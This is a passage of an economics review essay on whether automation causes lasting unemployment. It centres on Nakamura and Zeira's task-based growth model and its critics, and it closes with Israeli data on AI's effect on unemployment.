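To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research and research speed up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly and reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until about 2060. Weak links cause the delay in both cases. Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks because, if every task is essential, adding one creates another possible bottleneck and can reduce output. They instead model inventions such as the tractor as new ways to do old tasks.

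Economists now disagree mainly about how long the weak links will last. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Similarly, in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve with data, and the economy approaches full automation with a rising capital share even though tasks are hard to replace. Growth and the labor share depend on the speed of automation as well as the elasticity, and economists have much less evidence about the speed.

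Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, cite Zeira's work as an early study of machines replacing labor and ask who pays for the machines. Part of the money comes from workers' savings, which automation may reduce. They define "breakaway" as the point where savings from capital and AI income are enough to pay for further automation.

Suppose GDP is 100, further automation costs 20 a year, and owners of capital and AI save 30 percent of their income. If they receive half of GDP, they save 15 and still need workers' savings. If they receive 70 percent, they save 21 and can fund the automation themselves. Even if GDP had fallen to 98, they would still save 20.6. This illustrates one of the paper's main results, that automation can become self-financing even while it lowers output. Near full automation, total labor income can shrink while average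 pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Both results describe what could happen under stated conditions, and Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any economy is to breakaway.

Zeira's influence is easy to overstate, because many models share his structure without using his paper. Trammell and Korinek introduce their task-based chapter with "a model of CES automation from Zeira (1998)" (CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution), but they follow Aghion and colleagues' extended version. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that links spending on computing power to automation and growth, cites Aghion and colleagues but not Zeira. It uses a similar set of tasks with an elasticity below one and leaves out new tasks.

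GATE also shows how little detail these models include about people who lose their work. Users can assume either that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately and without cost, or that they never work again. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leaves out retraining, job search and temporary unemployment.

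## Zeira's own answer on automation and unemployment, 2018 to 2024

In a 2018 working paper, Zeira and Hideki Nakamura, an economist at Osaka City University, set out to correct two implications of the 1998 model that conflict with the historical record: a zero Solow residual and a labor share that falls to zero. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they add a continuing supply of new tasks for people. As a result, automation unemployment in the model shrinks over time and eventually disappears, which they call surprising.

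The claim applies only to automation unemployment, which covers people whose task a machine has just taken over and who have not yet found other work. An extension of the model adds people who are out of work because they did not suit the job they tried. If one match in ten fails, about 5.5 percent of the population stays unemployed for that reason, however little automation there is.

### Why automation needs new human tasks

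Suppose there are *T* tasks in all, of which machines do *M* and people do the remaining *T* − *M*. As in Zeira's 2006 model, each new machine costs more than the one before, so producers will go on replacing workers only if wages keep rising.

Wages in the model depend on the number of human tasks and on the labor share. With more human tasks there are fewer workers on each, which makes an extra worker more valuable. The formula is simplest when the elasticity of substitution is 2:

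wage = (T − M) / labor share

Suppose people do 20 tasks and receive 60 percent of income, which gives a wage of about 33. If the next machines cost five times as much as the last ones, producers will buy them only once the wage reaches about 167. The wage can reach that level if human tasks increase to 100 and the labor share stays at 60 percent, or if human tasks stay at 20 and the labor share drops to 12 percent. A high wage can go with a low labor share because expensive labor leads producers to shift spending toward the tasks that machines do.

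Nakamura and Zeira assume that the labor share never approaches zero, so the second way cannot continue forever. If automation goes on without limit, the number of tasks done by people must then grow faster than the number of automated tasks.

The effect on unemployment follows from simple division. Workers are spread evenly over the human tasks, and if machines take over Δ*M* of those tasks in one period, then

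automation unemployment ≤ ΔM / (T − M)

where *T* − *M* is the number of human tasks before the change. One newly automated task among 20 displaces at most 5 percent of workers, and one among 100 displaces at most 1 percent. (The figures are upper limits because some people were already out of work.)

In the example below, the elasticity is 2 and the labor share is constant. The cost of the newest machine quadruples whenever the number of automated tasks doubles, and that number grows by 10 percent each period. The rows are several periods apart.

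| Tasks done by machines | Cost of the newest machine | Tasks done by people | Tasks automated in the next period | Workers displaced, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 16 | 320 | 4 | 1.25% |
| 80 | 64 | 1,280 | 8 | 0.6% |

Machines take over more tasks in each row than in the one above, but those tasks account for a smaller share of the workforce.

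The argument does not prove that new human tasks will appear. Nakamura and Zeira suggest that automation helps to create them, since people have to build and maintain the machines, but the 2018 model does not explain how many there will be. In the model, if too few appear, wages stop rising and nobody buys new machines, so automation and the unemployment it causes both stop.

Nakamura and Zeira exclude the remaining possibility, that machines end up doing everything, because the labor share would then be zero. Their theorem therefore provides no evidence against full automation, which is what many economists of AI want to understand.

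New tasks also correct the model's Solow residual. Capital per worker eventually grows as fast as output per worker, and the residual then equals that growth rate times the labor share. If output per worker grows 2 percent a year and the labor share is 60 percent, the residual is 1.2 percent a year. Long-run growth in this version comes from new tasks, while automation determines how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. Zeira had reached a different result in 2006, that machines drive growth.

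### From an assumption to a result

In 2018 Nakamura and Zeira assumed that labor's share of income would remain positive. They defended the assumption by noting that the share has stayed near two thirds in many countries and over long periods. In their model, this assumption depends on the price of machines. With an elasticity of 2, the share stays positive only if the cost of the newest machine rises more than in proportion to the number of tasks already automated. If the cost rises more slowly, capital's share of income grows and labor's eventually falls toward zero.

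The published article (*Journal of Economic Growth*, June 2024) derives the positive labor share instead. Nakamura and Zeira now assume that inventing new tasks takes labor, and that inventors recover this cost by charging more than the cost of production while a task is new. The interest rate now depends on saving within the economy, whereas in the 2018 version the world market set it.

The proof of the positive share works by contradiction. People save out of their wages, and those savings become the next period's capital. Suppose that the labor share did fall toward zero. Savings would then become tiny relative to output, and the economy would soon have too little capital to produce even as much as before. But output in the model keeps growing, so the labor share must settle somewhere above zero. (If machines are expensive enough, the proof is shorter, because the minimum return that savers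 demand already keeps capital from taking all income.)

This is an advance on 2018 because it explains why machines can't take everything: workers' savings pay for them. It also shows that this could fail if the owners of capital reinvest enough of their own income, because automation would then no longer need workers' savings. This is the "breakaway" that Edhan and Hellman describe. Nakamura and Zeira write that their main result does not depend on their particular assumptions about saving, but their proof of the positive labor share in the case just described does use them.

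A period in the 2024 model lasts about 30 years. The first is 1685–1715 and the twelfth is 2015–2045, so the theorem compares one generation with another. It is little help in understanding a bad decade, and it gives no date by which automation unemployment should have become small.

### Cheaper machines and vanishing tasks

The economist Jeffrey Sachs has analyzed technical progress that makes existing machines cheaper as well as adding new ones. Cheaper machines weaken the argument, because producers may then keep automating even if wages don't rise. Nakamura and Zeira accept in the 2018 paper that falling machine costs raise their upper limit on unemployment, but they reply that costs can't fall very far, because the capital share would then reach 100 percent.

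The assumption about the labor share does leave little room for cheaper machines. With an elasticity of 2, halving the cost of every machine would raise the capital share an economy was heading for from 40 percent to 80 percent. If machines cost 60 percent less, workers would end up with nothing. Price falls that large would contradict the assumption, but that doesn't rule them out, and anyone who expects very cheap machines has good reason to doubt the assumption. The 2024 version handles a single fall in costs better, because strong demand for capital can push up interest rates and make machines expensive again.

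Another objection comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where an old task disappears whenever a new one arrives. If there are always 100 tasks and machines always do 40 of them, each newly automated task displaces one worker in 60. Because that proportion stays constant, automation unemployment never falls.

Nakamura and Zeira give two answers. The first is that when the elasticity is above one, producers gain from using every task available, so they have no reason to drop old ones. The second is that tasks represent the needs of a society, which rarely vanish. People still grow wheat, barley, olives and figs, and they still travel, though in machines rather than with animals. The first answer is sound within the model, but the second is less convincing because the same paper treats each task as a job. Jobs do vanish even when the need behind them remains, as the coachman's did although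 no machine took over driving the coach.

The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 percent of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. This is good evidence that new work appears on a large scale, and it supports the idea that new tasks keep appearing. But Nakamura and Zeira's argument requires new tasks to outpace automation, and a count of new jobs alone isn't enough to establish that.

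Job creation does not always reduce unemployment either. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, model AI that learns from workers, makes them more productive and displaces them if they and their employers fail to agree on new terms. In one of the model's three possible long-run outcomes, AI is limited, and job creation and unemployment are both higher than in an economy without AI.

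### Can the labor share fall to zero?

*Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) presents the most direct challenge to a positive labor share. It shows that saving alone can drive the share to zero, even without technical progress. People can accumulate machines without limit, but each person can supply only a limited amount of labor. As capital becomes plentiful, labor becomes expensive compared with robots, and producers automate one sector after another.

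The result holds only if machines could do any task at some price, and robots can be made without human labor at a limited cost. Some households must also be patient enough to keep saving, and consumers' spending must settle into fixed proportions as they get richer.

In Ray and Mookherjee's simplest example, the labor share depends on how much work a robot does compared with a person. If it does at most half as much, producing robots without human help is never profitable. Nobody uses robots, and the labor share stays at 50 percent. If a robot does more than half as much, robots can help make more robots at a limited cost, and the labor share goes to zero as long as the economy keeps growing. Workers don't necessarily become poorer, because in the general version of the model wages can rise forever while income from capital rises faster.

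Nakamura and Zeira respond briefly in the 2024 article that this model has no growth in the number of tasks. Ray and Mookherjee explain why this difference matters. They describe an exception in which people spread their spending equally over a growing number of goods, *n*, while machines take over only the first √*n*. With 100 goods, machines make 10 percent of them, and with 10,000 goods they make 1 percent. The labor share then stays above zero. Nakamura and Zeira's model works in much the same way.

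The two pairs of economists disagree about whether such a pattern is likely. Ray and Mookherjee think the pattern is hard to sustain, because consumers have to keep moving toward goods that are hard to automate even as those goods become more expensive. They also ask why new tasks should always favor people, when some might suit robots from the start. They put this question to Acemoglu and Restrepo, but it applies equally to Nakamura and Zeira, whose brief reply does not answer it. When Ray and Mookherjee add technical progress that can improve people, robots and other machines equally easily, the labor share again goes to zero.

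### The elasticity has to be above one

Unlike many economists of AI, Nakamura and Zeira assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above one. They need this assumption because otherwise producers would not want the new tasks. With an elasticity below one, a new task is another possible bottleneck, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. More human tasks would then lower wages rather than raise them, and the argument about adoption would fail.

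The available estimates are below the threshold. Nakamura and Zeira cite two studies, by Goos and colleagues (2014) and Gregory and colleagues (2022), which put the elasticity between tasks within industries at about 0.9. They argue that their model concerns the whole economy, where the elasticity "should be higher."

They may be right, since a customer can switch between products more easily than a factory can skip a step in making one. But broad categories such as food, housing and health care are also poor replacements for one another, and the reply contains no estimate for the economy as a whole. The small gap between 0.9 and 1 matters because the model behaves differently below 1 than above it. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), which studies automation in a model where workers and firms must search for each other, also finds that an elasticity above 1 makes technological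 unemployment fall as the economy expands. In that model, faster automation raises unemployment whatever the elasticity, as long as the machines are worth using.

Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that much depends on the labor share. They write in 2018 that if it keeps declining to zero, unemployment caused by automation may stay at a stable level and never disappear. They leave the question open, writing "We shall wait and see."

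### The public version of the argument

Zeira and Nakamura presented their result in a 2018 column for VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research. They begin with self-driving cars, robots and artificial intelligence that can replace "smart jobs," and then show that people have long feared machines would cause unemployment. The Luddites rebelled against textile machinery in 1811–1817. In 1928, when American unemployment was only 4.2 percent, a *New York Times* reporter blamed machines for idle workers. Zeira and Nakamura argue that two centuries of experience have not borne out this fear.

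The column states the conclusion more boldly than the paper does, saying that automation unemployment "will not rise" and will go down to zero "at the end of times." But it also advises readers to treat the prediction with caution, because economic models are better at explaining processes than at forecasting. It adds that the labor share has slipped to around 60 percent of GDP, which it describes as far from a fall to zero.

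It is unclear whether Zeira would extend this optimism to generative AI. The column appeared four years before ChatGPT, and the newest working paper that RePEc lists for him, "The Rise of the Educated Class," dates from 2021. The theorem describes what happens under certain conditions. It is not his forecast for the current technology or his view on other risks from AI.

### What Israeli unemployment data can show

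Studies of earlier automation have found differing effects on employment. The survey in Nakamura and Zeira's 2024 article includes studies in which the effect of robots varies by country, one that found no significant effect in Italy, and one that found a positive link between automation and employment. Only a few years of data exist for generative AI.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Israel, Zeira's own country. *How Artificial Intelligence Changed the Composition of the Unemployed in Israel* (Debowy, Epstein and Weiss, 2026) uses official labor force surveys from January 2019 to September 2025 to test whether unemployment had risen more in occupations where AI can do much of the work than in others. All three researchers work at the Taub Center, an independent research institute in Jerusalem. People from the occupations at highest risk made up 14–16 percent of the unemployed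 in 2019–2022 and 20–25 percent in 2025.

Most of that change seems to have other causes, such as a slowdown in the high-tech industry and the aftermath of the pandemic. Debowy and his co-authors estimate that AI explains only 2–6 percent of it. They reach this figure by applying their results for two occupations to all other high-risk occupations.

| | Software programmers | Telephone sales representatives |
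|---|---|---|
| Rise in unemployment rate, 2022 to 2024–2025 | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Part of the rise due to AI | 12–20% | 10–26% |

AI therefore added about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate in these occupations. Roughly a quarter of a million people work in them, so the higher figure means about 1,000 unemployed workers. Overall unemployment in Israel did not rise.

These small numbers are equally compatible with Nakamura and Zeira's theory and with one in which automation unemployment grows for decades. The study covers less than a quarter of one period in the 2024 model. It doesn't measure the number of new tasks or the long-run labor share, and because it compares occupations with each other, it can't detect an effect that AI has on all of them at once. A sharp rise in unemployment next year would not refute Nakamura and Zeira's theorem either, because the theorem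 is about the distant future.

The data are more useful for checking the model's assumption about displaced workers. In the basic 2018 version, they all find another task after one period, whatever their skills. Debowy and colleagues attribute part of AI's effect on programmers to a poorer match between job seekers and vacancies, possibly because employers now prefer experienced staff. Displaced workers whose skills employers no longer want may therefore struggle to find work even when there are vacancies.

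In their 2024 article, Nakamura and Zeira show that technical progress favoring skilled work lowers the labor share only if machines that replace skilled workers cost less than machines that replace unskilled ones, a condition they call "rather unlikely." In Israel, the occupations most exposed to AI had lower unemployment than average in 2022 and slightly higher unemployment by 2025, and programmers were among those affected. Unemployment rates don't measure what the software costs, but they are a reason to check Nakamura and Zeira's judgment against actual prices.
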